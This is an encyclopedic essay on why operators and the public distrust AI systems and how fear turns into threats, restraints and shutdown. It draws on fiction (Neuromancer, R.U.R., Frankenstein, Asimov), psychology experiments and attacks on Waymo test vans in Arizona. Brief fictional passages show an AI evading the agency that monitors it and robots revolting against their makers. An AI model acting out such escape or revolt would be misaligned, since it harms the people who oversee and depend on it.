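# Distrust of AI systems by their operators: how fear leads to threats and shapes control

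## What distrust of an AI system by its operators means

Distrust of an AI system by its operators is the suspicion that the system has aims of its own, held by the engineers, companies and agencies that run or supervise it and can stop it. Some operators respond by checking the system's work more closely. Others threaten it, cut back what it can do, or shut it down. Psychologists, engineers who study automation, theorists of conflict and lawyers have written about parts of this process, but novelists and playwrights described most of it earlier.

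William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) depicts such distrust. Case, a hacker, has taken a job that involves an AI. His partner, a recording of a dead hacker's mind, guesses that the job is to cut the hardware restraints that keep the AI from getting smarter. "Every AI ever built has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead," he tells Case, in a line that the novelist Rudy Rucker picked out when he reread the book in 2023. In a longer excerpt reprinted by a blogger who writes as the one-handed economist, the partner names the underlying worry: "Autonomy, that's the bugaboo". An AI may work hard and earn some free time, but the Turing police wipe it once it starts to look for ways to improve its own intelligence. The study guide LitCharts describes the Turing police as an international agency that monitors AIs so that they do not grow too powerful or self-aware.

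The speech contains a suspicion about what the machines want, a threat in place before any particular machine has misbehaved, and an institution built on both that also acts against people. When Turing agents arrest Case, they charge him with "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence". His partner has already admitted that he cannot see how anyone would tell the AI's own moves from those of the company that owns it, so the agency uses force on whoever it can reach. This fails, and by the end of the novel the AI has merged with a second one and erased the agency's records.

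Rucker thinks the image of a shotgun aimed at an AI's forehead has dated badly. He points out that current AIs run as processes on many machines at once, so there is no single place to aim. He is right about that, but an operator can still achieve what the gun was for by ending a running process, withdrawing the system's permissions, retraining it, or deleting the copies the operator holds. Rucker's objection does apply to copies that other people hold, because the operator cannot reach them.

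For operators, the shotgun is a figure of speech for the power to shut a system down. No documented case has come to light of an AI developer's staff drawing a firearm on an AI system. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this has never happened, because a company would have little reason to publicise it, but there is no evidence that it has. The people on record as raising weapons against machines were bystanders, who attacked vehicles and robots.

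### Operators, agency and coercion

An operator here is a person or organisation that runs or supervises an AI system and, crucially, can stop it. A hospital that runs a diagnostic system is an operator, and so is the company that supplies the system if it can still cut off access. A pedestrian who meets a driverless car is a bystander. The general public and governments may fear AI much more than its operators do, but they act on that fear in other ways.

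Autonomy is a system's capacity to act without someone directing it at each step. An engineer can roughly measure it by how long the system works unattended. Perceived agency is the degree to which observers believe a system plans, chooses and acts on aims of its own, whether or not it does. People don't suspect a thermostat of having hidden plans, even though it runs for years without instructions. A chatbot that produces text only when someone types to it has little autonomy in this sense, yet its user may believe it has moods and plans of its own.

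A coercive response uses threats, force or forced shutdown to try to make a machine, or the people behind it, comply or stop. The arrest of Case and the wiping of an AI both count, but switching a system off overnight to replace a faulty part does not.

Distrust is a judgement about what a thing will do, fear is an emotion, and precaution is a policy that someone can follow in any mood. The three are easily confused, but people on an ordinary flight can show the differences. A nervous passenger may accept that flying is very safe and still grip the armrest. She is afraid, but she does not distrust the aircraft. The man next to her is calm and fastens his seat belt because the airline requires it, so he is taking a precaution without being afraid. The pilot has seen one fuel gauge misread on two earlier trips. She distrusts that gauge and works out the remaining fuel another way, but she feels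 no alarm.

An operator can install a shutdown switch as a precaution without being afraid of the system. Concluding that the operator was afraid requires other evidence, such as what they said at the time or a reaction out of proportion to anything the system had done.

### The causal chain, and an early version of it on stage

The process that leads from suspicion to control begins when someone believes a machine has aims (perceived agency). They conclude that those aims could endanger their safety, work or standing (perceived threat), and this frightens them. Fear leads some of them to threaten, restrain or destroy the machine, whose behaviour may or may not change in response. How people interpret the episode eventually shapes institutions, including rules, agencies and legal powers of shutdown.

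None of these steps necessarily leads to the next. Many people credit a robot vacuum cleaner with a personality and find it endearing. Someone may recognise a real danger and stay calm, or become frightened and do nothing. Evidence that people see agency in machines is therefore not evidence that they will attack the machines, and a law on shutdown does not show that its drafters were afraid.

Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* depicts nearly the whole sequence. It gave English the word "robot", which Čapek's brother Josef coined from *robota*, meaning drudgery or servitude, according to Seton Hill University's web page on the play. The robots are artificial people made of flesh, more like products of genetic engineering than metal machines. Paul Selver changed the text considerably when he translated it, so the details below come from the 1923 English version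 and may not all be Čapek's.

In the first act of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the factory's managers say that a robot will occasionally throw down whatever it is holding, stand still and gnash its teeth. The head of robot training calls this a breakdown in the mechanism, and Domin, the general manager, calls it a flaw that has to be removed. Helena, a visitor who wants to liberate the robots, thinks it may be a sort of revolt. The behaviour alone doesn't show who is right. Robots that have such attacks are destroyed in the stamping mill, which amounts to scrapping a defective product if the managers are right, but to an execution for disobedience if Helena is. In cases like this, whether a shutdown looks like maintenance or coercion depends on how much agency the onlooker sees in the machine.

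Ten years later the managers have more evidence of danger. Newspapers report that robot soldiers have killed over seven hundred thousand civilians, apparently on their commander's orders, and that robots at Le Havre have formed an organisation and issued a manifesto to all other robots. Domin has started carrying a revolver, and tells Helena, now his wife, that it got into his pocket by mistake. Her servant Nana says the robots scare her more than spiders do. Nana turns out to be right about the danger, which shows that a fear can be correct without being based on the evidence. Her reasons are poor: the robots have no young, the dog howls at them, and making them is against God's will.

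In the play, an operator also threatens a machine to see what it will do. Radius, the robot in charge of the library, has smashed some statues and announced that he wants to be master over people. A strict order requires any robot to be sent to the mill after an attack. Dr Gall, who runs the factory's experiments, watches Radius's eyes while telling him that the mill will kill him painfully and grind him to powder. Radius trembles. Gall then withdraws the threat while listening to the robot's heart, and Radius relaxes. Afterward, Gall says he no longer believes Radius is a robot. Radius's response to the threat makes him seem to have more agency, and because perceived agency began the sequence, the sequence can reinforce itself.

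Threats of this kind work only on a robot that wants to avoid harm. In the first act of Čapek's play, Helena asks a robot named Sulla what would happen to her in the dissecting room, and Sulla answers, with no sign of concern, that she would "cease to move". Domin asks another robot, Marius, whether he is afraid of death, and Marius says no. Gall was then adding pain nerves to new robots so that they would stop damaging themselves at work, but a robot that protects itself from damage can also be threatened with it. Even so, threats control the robots poorly. Before Gall arrives, Radius has already told Helena that he would rather go to the mill than work for her. The robots later revolt and wipe out humanity. The Conversation's *AI slaves* traces much of the later fear of robot uprisings to this play, in which Čapek deliberately portrayed the robots as slaves set against masters.

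### The Frankenstein complex

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) had followed the same sequence a century earlier with a single creature. In Aberystwyth University's summary, on a page about the fear of technology, Victor Frankenstein agrees to make a companion for the being he has created and abandoned. Partway through, he grows afraid that she may be less compliant than the first and that the two might breed, and he tears her apart while the first creature watches. The creature then kills Victor's closest friend and his bride. Victor destroyed the companion before she was alive, out of fear of what she might do, and this led to the violence he had hoped to prevent.

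Isaac Asimov named this fear the "Frankenstein complex", after the novel. The phrase first appeared in his story "Little Lost Robot" in March 1947, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster*. Asimov, who disapproved of the fear, elsewhere defined it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". He argued that a robot is an artefact like any other. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, and nobody treats these as signs of dread. His fictional robots had the Three Laws of Robotics built in for the same purpose. The First Law is that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. His account of precaution without fear is hard to fault as a description of good engineering.

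Asimov's own story suggests that the fear is not always unreasoning. In the 1947 sentence that introduces the term, quoted in Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex*, the complex is said to have "a certain justification", which is given as the reason for having a First Law. In the story, a research station has ordered robots with the second half of the First Law removed, so that they will not keep dragging staff away from harmless radiation. A researcher loses his temper with one and tells it to get lost, and it hides among sixty-two others that look exactly like it. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, works out how the weakened law could let it kill. It could drop a weight over someone, knowing that it was able to catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. When she exposes the robot, it attacks her, and her colleagues destroy it with gamma rays. Calvin's alarm rested on a defect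 that she could describe and test for. The public in the story fears every robot, and the company hunts for this one partly to keep the public from finding out. Asimov's label covers both attitudes, so it is of little use for telling them apart.

The history of the term "Frankenstein complex" is also more complicated than Asimov suggested. In 1964 he presented himself as breaking with a stock plot in which robots "were created and destroyed their creator". SF Encyclopedia calls this a trifle disingenuous, because Eando Binder had published a sympathetic robot story, "I, Robot", in January 1939. In that story a falling object kills the robot's inventor, and his housekeeper immediately assumes the robot murdered him and calls in armed men. The roboticist Robin Murphy, in Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), argues that Asimov coined the term in response to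 Binder's stories. She also distinguishes the complex, which concerns what intelligent robots will do, from the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a machine that looks almost human. Murphy calls whether people really have the complex "a source of endless debate", though researchers have built a questionnaire to measure it. Answers to a questionnaire can establish that people expect robots to turn on them, but calling that expectation irrational requires a separate argument about the robots.

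### The fear of uprising among other fears

Fear of revolt has usually been accompanied by other fears. In their early coverage of electronic computers, from the 1940s on, newspapers predicted mass redundancy, a human race reduced to "dial-watchers", and extinction (Oxford University Press blog, 2018). The press found a pilot model of Alan Turing's ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb", although nobody had evidence that the machine had any desires.

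For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear, with control determining which of the two prevails. In the pair they call dominance and uprising, people hope that AI will give them power over others and fear that the same power will turn on them. Dihal has explained elsewhere that the hopes are unstable because the qualities a machine would need to fulfil them would also let it choose not to. For example, a machine soldier good enough to outwit an enemy might also outwit its own commander.

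In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain online about the eight ideas, weighting the sample to be nationally representative. The table gives their results for the four fears.

| Hope | Matching fear | Concerned about the fear | Think the fear likely to come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's human identity | 38% | 12% |
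| Ease: freedom from work | Obsolescence: machines replace people | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification: AI meets every desire | Alienation: people prefer machines to each other | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns on its makers | 45% | 30% |

Fewer people worried about uprising than about obsolescence or alienation, but more thought it likely than thought alienation likely. Just 7% found the prospect exciting. Respondents read only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", and a person can worry about that without imagining that a computer would ever attack anyone. The 45% is better read as concern about losing power to computers, and an unknown part of that concern is fear of a hostile machine.

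Unpredictability may also contribute to distrust. In *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Tlili (2025) compares AI systems that produce results their makers did not expect to monsters that escape their creators' control, and suggests that both frighten people for the same reason. This is his interpretation, and he has no data to test it. In the British survey, a quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, and 36 answers amounted to little more than "scary" or "creepy".

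The survey respondents were members of the public, answering years before most of them had used a system that could hold a conversation. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and some said that companies would go ahead whatever anyone thought. Operators, by contrast, know the particular system, have seen it fail, and can turn it off. That could make them calmer than the public or give them better reasons to be afraid, and a national survey cannot show which.

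## How a machine comes to be seen as a threatening agent

To suspect a machine of something, a person must believe it has some kind of mind. Disliking the machine or worrying that it will break down requires no such belief. Psychologists call forming beliefs about whether something has a mind "mind perception", and they commonly divide it into judgements of agency (planning, thought and self-control) and judgements of experience (feelings such as hunger, joy or anger). According to *I, Robot*, a 2020 psychology paper, earlier research found that people credit robots with a medium amount of agency and no experience.

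An observer may wonder what a machine could do to people if it seems to have agency, and what people could do to it if it seems to have experience. In *R.U.R.*, Marius seems to have agency without experience, since he can answer a question about death and says he is not afraid of it. Radius seems to have both, since he trembles at a threat.

### Unpredictable machines

*On seeing human* (2007) proposes that people see minds in machines more readily when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to explain and predict what the machine will do, or when they lack company. The second condition reflects what psychologists call "effectance motivation", the wish to understand and control one's surroundings. Most people know far more about human motives than about software, so when a machine does something odd, a motive is the explanation that comes to mind most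 easily.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested this idea in six studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. They first asked 49 students how often their computers malfunctioned and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own. Students who reported more malfunctions tended to see more of a mind in their computers (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among another 63 students, those who reported more malfunctions also tended to say that their computer seemed to have beliefs and desires, though this correlation was weaker (0.34). These correlations do not show that malfunctions cause the impression, because students who understand computers poorly might both have more trouble with them and describe them more loosely.

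A second study dealt with that problem by changing only the description. Thirty-two people rated 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, with no mention of the owner choosing, which made it seem unpredictable. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets slightly higher for having minds, intentions and emotions, with an average of 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.69 for the predictable ones. The difference was reliable, but both averages were near the "not at all" end of the scale.

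Waytz and colleagues asked a separate group of 39 people whether predictable or unpredictable movement was more typical of humans, and 62% chose predictable. So erratic gadgets probably don't remind people of humans simply because people think of humans as unpredictable. In later studies, brain scans showed activity similar to that of people thinking about other people's minds, which makes it less likely that participants were only speaking figuratively. Giving people an incentive to predict a machine's behaviour also made them see it as more humanlike. In the last study, thinking of a thing as humanlike made it seem easier to understand and predict. That could make the habit hard to break, because people feel they understand the thing whether or not their explanation is right.

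People can see a mind in a machine without fearing it. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Nicholas Epley, one of Waytz's co-authors, gives the example of a driver who attributes a mind to a car that will not start and gets angry at it. Waytz and Norton (2014) even recommend some unpredictability in robots that do emotional work, because people's interactions with one robot got worse when it behaved predictably.

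Harm and loss of control probably lead people to see a machine as a threatening agent. Waytz and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people more readily attributed negative and unexpected events to an intentional agent. In another experiment, researchers gave some people control over a set of moving marbles and denied it to others. Those without control spoke more of the marbles as intending things. The researchers counted words, so this group may just have said more overall. If the finding holds, an operator who loses control of a system may start to see more intention in it at that moment, even if its aims have not changed.

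Comments in a small Korean survey, *Robots in the City* (2026), show the difference between fearing an agent and fearing a fault. A woman in her thirties was especially uneasy about a humanoid robot because its purpose and role were hard to know. A man of about the same age worried that a robot might malfunction and that he would bump into it. He could have this worry without thinking the robot had a mind.

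### Robots that can disregard orders

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested whether autonomy makes robots seem threatening. They showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told the rest that the robots could only follow commands. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the researchers recruited 176 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

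The researchers measured realistic threats, which endanger people's safety, jobs or resources, and identity threats, which endanger what makes humans distinct. A robot that could take a warehouse worker's job poses a realistic threat, while a machine that can paint poses an identity threat if it makes people feel that human creativity means less. Participants who saw the supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as more threatening in both ways. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

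The video's effects on attitudes appeared, statistically, to pass through both kinds of threat, and realistic threat was often the stronger mediator. This suggests that people who oppose robotics after seeing an autonomous robot do so more because they expect to lose safety or work than because they feel less special. *Robot Anthropomorphism and Performance*, by Yogeeswaran et al., reports an earlier experiment that also linked both threats to very humanlike robots, especially ones that outperform humans.

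The 2017 experiment cannot separate the effect of autonomy from that of the ability to disobey, because the autonomous robots were also the ones that could ignore an order. A robot vacuum cleaner can plan its own route without being able to ignore an instruction to stop, and operators have most reason to care about the ability to ignore that instruction. The researchers had told participants that the machines could disregard people, so feeling somewhat threatened was a sensible response.

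### The Corion experiments

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They separated autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. They ran four preregistered experiments (with predictions and methods published in advance) with 2,702 American adults in total. Every participant read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks things up.

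In Experiment 1, 254 people read one of two descriptions of Corion. The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time and acted independently of others. When a cool breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on, dropped its calculations and chose to read about wind and heat instead. The other version could not turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. Because the autonomous version had its own goals and could also work unattended, the experiment varied perceived agency in the full sense.

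Readers rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 74.7 out of 100 on average, and the other Corion's at 11.6. The effect on fear was far smaller. Agreement that AI may be harmful rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, a Cohen's d of 0.28. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. At 0.28, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous description would have about a 58% chance of reporting more concern than a randomly chosen reader of the other one, compared with 50% if the description had no effect.

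The effect is so small partly because participants judged the autonomy of Corion, but the harm from robots and AIs in general, including harm to future generations. Reading about one assistant that likes to study the weather gives people little reason to change their minds about all AI. The experiment did not measure how threatening they found Corion itself.

Support for bans on advanced AI did not change significantly (d = 0.12). Across the experiments, people who saw more harm in AI also supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Even if this link were entirely causal, a rise of 0.28 in perceived harm would raise support for bans by only about 0.14. That is close to what the researchers observed and too small to detect reliably with a sample of 254. The result is therefore weak evidence that feeling threatened makes no difference to policy views.

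Readers who saw Corion described as autonomous also agreed more that robots and AIs deserve respectful treatment (d = 0.44), a larger effect than the one on harm. This fits the proposal in *Robocalypse?*, a paper on attitudes to robots, that growing autonomy increases both positive and negative evaluations.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 256 new people but varied whether Corion could feel. The sentient Corion took intense pleasure in the breeze, while the non-sentient one felt nothing. Sentience raised perceived harm (d = 0.32) and, unlike autonomy, support for bans (d = 0.30). It also made Corion seem much more autonomous (d = 1.64), although the description concerned feelings. The rise in perceived harm might therefore have come from the autonomy that people inferred.

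Experiments 3 and 4 could separate the effects of autonomy and sentience because each participant read about both. Corion was described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The table shows the results for harm and bans. Its approximate values were converted from the test statistics in the paper.

| Experiment | Participants | Capacity | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
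| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Rose (d = 0.28) | No significant change (d = 0.12) |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Rose (d = 0.32) | Rose (d = 0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | Rose (d about 0.24) | No significant change |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | No significant change | Fell (d about 0.15) |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | Rose (d about 0.11) | No significant change |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | No significant change | No significant change |

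Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in Experiment 2, where participants read nothing about autonomy and could make their own assumptions about it. This supports the view that the perceived threat comes from a machine's agency more than from its feelings. Pauketat and colleagues also consider whether the results for sentience differed because news coverage had changed, since they ran Experiment 3 after ChatGPT appeared, or because the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience" clashed with people's usual way of thinking. They removed the labels for Experiment 4, and sentience still had no effect on perceived harm. Autonomy's effect was weak, however. In Experiment 4, the largest of the four, it explained about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm.

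The paper's meta-analysis of all four experiments is weak evidence against this, because it measures how much people react to a description overall and is of little use for judging how afraid they are. Sentience had a larger average effect (0.90) than autonomy (0.70), but those averages cover seven outcomes, including whether people noticed that Corion was autonomous or sentient, where the effects were enormous. Leaving out those two measures gave consistent results, but the average still included mind perception and moral concern, which sentience strongly influences.

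### Why autonomy raised opposition in 2017 but not in 2026

Złotowski and colleagues found that autonomous robots increased opposition to robotics research. In three experiments, Pauketat and colleagues found no such effect of autonomy on support for bans. The two teams showed people different material, asked different questions and asked them at different times.

The 2017 participants watched physical robots that could supposedly disregard commands, whereas Corion is described without a body and disobeys nobody. Whichever description they had seen, all participants in the Corion experiments then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Reading about this mistreatment may well have reduced any alarm. Disobedience seems the most likely reason for the stronger reaction in 2017, although the video could also have contributed.

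The questions about opposition were not equivalent either. Opposing robotics research is a direct response to an alarming robot. The 2026 scale had three items on banning advanced developments, including a global ban on "AI-enhanced humans" and a ban on developing sentience. Someone alarmed by an assistant that sets its own goals could easily have no view on enhanced humans. Dropping the sentience item did not change the result in Experiment 1, but the mismatch between Corion and the bans remains.

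Timing probably explains less. Americans in 2017 had not yet used chatbots that could hold a long conversation, but many had by Experiment 3, and this familiarity might have made autonomy seem ordinary. The arrival of ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation, though, because autonomy left support for bans unchanged in Experiment 1 as well as in the later experiments. An experiment could test these explanations against each other by showing people both an obedient and a disobedient autonomous system and asking about both research and bans.

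### Control over the situation

Participants in the experiments described so far read or watched from a distance, but in *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019), 125 people interacted with a virtual reality character in a laboratory. They believed the character embodied a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. The researchers distinguished a proximal threat, to the person's immediate physical safety, from a distal one, to the idea that humans are unique. They proposed that both contribute to a general experience of threat, which makes people reject the technology.

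The results fitted that model. People's sense of control and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and people who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. The evidence is correlational, so general anxiety could explain why the same people reported little control, felt threatened and disliked the system. Being assessed by a human can also be unpleasant, and a personality test is not typical of the systems that most people work with.

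A participant in a headset can only sit through the conversation or leave. If control reduces threat, operators should be calmer than that participant as long as they believe the off switch works, and particularly alarmed if they begin to doubt it.

However, Mays (2024), in *Authentic impediments*, found more fear of robots among people with a high internal locus of control, the belief that what happens to them depends on their own actions. People who are used to being in charge may have more to lose from a machine that acts on its own. Companies may well choose such people to supervise important systems, though Mays did not study these supervisors. She also found more fear among people who felt less competent with technology, which suggests that operators, who probably feel more competent with it, would be less afraid.

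### Machines that look too human

A machine can also seem threatening without doing anything. According to the human-distinctiveness hypothesis, people want their own group to be clearly different from others, and a robot that resembles a human too closely makes that difference less clear. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) compare such a robot to an impostor, someone who claims to belong to a group without meeting its criteria. Groups often treat impostors harshly, partly because impostors make the group's boundary less certain.

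Ferrari and colleagues showed 182 Italians photographs of mechanical robots, humanoids with a roughly human shape, or androids built as copies of a human body. Participants rated the damage the robots might do to humans and human identity on a seven-point scale. Androids scored 3.23, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19. Human appearance statistically accounted for the difference. Participants also credited androids with more feelings, but this did not explain the higher damage ratings.

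The researchers then showed all three types of robot to 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, and asked how much each blurred the boundary between humans and machines. Androids scored 4.47, humanoids 2.72 and mechanical robots 1.73. Perceived damage followed the same order, at 4.16, 3.08 and 2.78, and the blurring partly explained the differences in perceived damage.

The "damage" measure in these studies covered several worries. One of its four items was about whether the robot lessened the value of human existence, which is an identity threat. Another was about whether it could easily be used for evil, which is a fear of the people using it. Only the item saying that the robot would "soon control humans" described a machine acting as a threatening agent. The average rating for androids in the first study was also below the scale's midpoint of 4, so participants mostly disagreed that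 the robots would do damage, but less firmly when the robot looked human.

*I, Robot*, the 2020 replication with 55 Dutch university students, again found that human appearance blurred the boundary and that the blurring accounted for perceived damage. A second study of 60 students added questions about the robots' minds. Perceived experience did not explain the blurring, and perceived agency helped to explain it only in the comparison between humanoids and androids. People who saw more agency in a robot expected more damage from it when the robot was mechanical (a correlation of 0.37) or humanoid (0.31), but for androids the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant (0.19).

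Most AI systems have no body that could be mistaken for a person's, so the results for mechanical robots are more relevant to them. These results suggest that identity threat can begin with appearance, while a belief in the machine's agency may separately contribute to fear. With 60 participants, the apparent difference between robot types could easily be due to chance. Appearance and autonomy can also have a combined effect. The review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 369 people watched videos of café robots that differed in both. Participants were least willing to use the android, especially when it was fully autonomous, and a sense of threat to human identity helped explain their reluctance.

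People who feel that a machine threatens human identity do not always want to keep it away. In an experiment from *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants watched a video that led them to believe either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those led to believe in robot minds felt a greater threat to human distinctiveness (5.06 against 4.08), but they saw no greater danger to safety or jobs and were more comfortable with robots. Since realistic threat was often the stronger mediator in 2017, an operator's worry that a system will cause damage probably predicts hostility better than a feeling that it makes humans less distinctive.

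### From volunteers to operators

These studies mostly recorded what volunteers said about machines they would never have to work with. Corion does not exist, and the robots in the distinctiveness studies were shown in photographs. Some participants worked with AI professionally, including 12% of those in the first Corion experiment and 24% of those in the fourth. But using an AI tool at work is very different from running a system and being responsible for stopping it, and none of the experiments was designed to study trained operators.

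Effectance motivation, the desire to understand and predict one's surroundings, could make operators either more or less likely to see intentions in their system. They have a strong incentive to predict what it will do, and Waytz and colleagues found that such an incentive makes people see more humanlike qualities in a machine. But operators also have technical explanations that ordinary users lack. An engineer who can trace a strange output to a corrupted file does not need to suppose that the system wanted to produce it. Operators would be most likely to see an intention when the stakes are high and they have no technical explanation, which is fairly common with AI systems whose developers cannot fully explain their behaviour.

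Prior beliefs may also matter more than anything the machine does. Mays varied a robot's human-likeness, gender and status, and none of the three significantly affected fear of robots. The strongest predictors were people's existing beliefs about robots, including whether robots have agency and whether they threaten human identity. Two operators could therefore read the same log of an unexpected action and reach different conclusions about the system. The direction of influence is uncertain here too, because fear may lead people to see more agency in robots. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* includes a study with the same problem. The study measured threat to uniqueness only after people had stated whether they would work with an AI, so the paper treats the link between threat and willingness as a correlation.

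Experience with a real machine does not reliably calm people. *Safe Spot* (2024) studied how safe people felt around a four-legged robot. Those who had met such a robot in person rated it slightly less safe than those who knew it only from online videos (3.3 against 3.5), the opposite of what the researchers expected. Some participants blamed sudden or inconsistent movements, and one found the robot more threatening when it raised or lowered its head at the last moment. Yet when the robot walked straight towards participants, the researchers found no evidence that those with earlier experience kept a different distance from it.

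## How fear turns into threats and violence against machines

Most people who are afraid of a machine keep away from it. A pedestrian who distrusts driverless cars waits for one to pass, and a worker who thinks a robot arm might swing out stands further back. Fear alone therefore cannot explain why some people throw rocks at self-driving cars or point guns at them.

### Why frightened people usually retreat

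Appraisal theory, a psychological account of emotion, holds that what people feel depends on how they judge their situation. Richard Lazarus, one of its founders, distinguished primary appraisal, in which people judge whether something they care about is in danger, from secondary appraisal, in which they judge what they can do about it. Suppose a man on a narrow pavement expects a delivery robot to hit him. If he can step into a doorway, he feels a moment's alarm and steps aside. He will be much more frightened if he has a wall on one side and traffic on the other.

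Anger also begins with a sense that something is wrong, but it involves different judgements. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) linked fear to uncertainty and a sense that circumstances control events, and anger to certainty and a sense that a person controls them. In their studies, fearful people estimated risks pessimistically and angry people estimated them optimistically. Anger should therefore make confronting a machine look safer than fear does. Someone who thinks a company had no right to send a driverless van down her street has someone to blame, and is more likely to attack the van than someone who worries that it might hit her and so has a reason to stay indoors.

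Frightened animals attack when they cannot get away. In the laboratory, Robert and Caroline Blanchard found that wild rats fled from an approaching person if they had an escape route, tended to freeze if they had none, and attacked when the person came very close. Rats are a poor guide to how people treat test vehicles, and a person on a public road can nearly always walk away. But people can feel trapped even when they are physically free to leave. A resident cannot easily move house to avoid a fleet of test vehicles, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone believes nowhere is safe.

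*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), by the communication researcher Kim Witte, uses similar judgements to explain why frightening health campaigns work on some people and backfire on others. In Witte's extended parallel process model, a person first judges how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they then judge whether the recommended response works and whether they could carry it out, which Witte calls efficacy. A smoker who believes that quitting prevents cancer, and that she can quit, will try to quit, which Witte calls danger control. If she believes the warning but doubts that she can quit, she will turn to what Witte calls fear control, trying to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting the people who raised it.

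An operator with a working off switch has high efficacy because she can stop the system if it alarms her, so she has no need to hit it. A bystander without a switch can complain to the council or call the police, but if he thinks nobody will listen, he faces a threat he believes in and can do nothing about. Witte's model predicts that most people in his position will look away or tell themselves the danger is exaggerated. It does not predict violence, though resentment of whoever seems responsible could be a step towards it.

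A weapon changes a person's judgement about whether he can cope. A man who felt powerless against the vans passing his house feels more in control once he is armed, even though the vans are as dangerous as before. The feeling may be mistaken, because damaging one van does not alter the software that drives the others, and threats do not frighten a van any more than they frighten the robot Sulla in *R.U.R.* A gun can still frighten a person sitting in the van. This account of weapons is an inference from the theories of Lazarus and Witte, neither of whom was writing about machines.

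People who attack a machine out of fear may not believe that it has aims. They may be terrified, for example, that a van's sensors will miss a child. An attack is evidence that the attacker feared the machine's agency only if there is some sign that they thought it would choose to do harm. The best available signs are what attackers said they wanted and whom they used force against.

### The attacks on test vans in Chandler, Arizona

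Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, began testing vans in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in 2016 or 2017. Police there recorded at least 21 attacks on the vans over about two years. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Driverless vehicles meet with animosity*, people threw rocks at the vans, slashed a tyre and tried to run vans off the road. One woman screamed at a van to get out of her neighbourhood. A man pulled up beside another van and threatened the employee inside with a piece of plastic pipe.

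In the most serious case, on 1 August 2018, a 69-year-old man came out of his home and pointed a .22-calibre revolver at a passing van. The Truth About Cars' *Guns, Drunks, and Rage* (2018) reports that he aimed at both the van and its human safety driver, and that he hoped to scare the driver. Consistent with that account, police arrested him for aggravated assault, an offence against a person, as well as disorderly conduct, according to Quartz's *I don't want to be their real-world mistake*. He pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct that December, according to the Miami Herald's *Self-driving cars are under siege from gun-wielding, tire-slashing Arizonans, cops say*. Descriptions of the incident as a man pulling a gun on a robot omit the safety driver, who had the most reason to be frightened.

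He told police that he "despises and hates those cars" and mentioned that Uber had killed someone. His fear of self-driving cars had some basis, since an Uber test car had struck and killed a pedestrian in neighbouring Tempe that March. But the death was a poor reason to fear this van, because the van belonged to another company and the Uber car's safety driver had been distracted at the time, according to KTAR's *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area*. His wife said he had become obsessed with the vans. Hatred, a recent death and vehicles that kept passing his driveway are enough to explain what he did, and nothing he is reported to have said suggests that he thought the vans wanted to hurt anyone.

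A couple in Chandler gave the fullest explanation of any of the attackers. Police warned the husband after several reports that he had tried to force vans off the road, once by driving head-on at one until it stopped. The couple told the New York Times that the trouble started when a van nearly hit their ten-year-old son as he played in a cul-de-sac. The husband said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in a test. She also said that her husband "finds it entertaining to brake hard" in front of the vans. The couple described fear for their child, resentment at not being consulted and amusement, none of which required them to believe that the vans had intentions.

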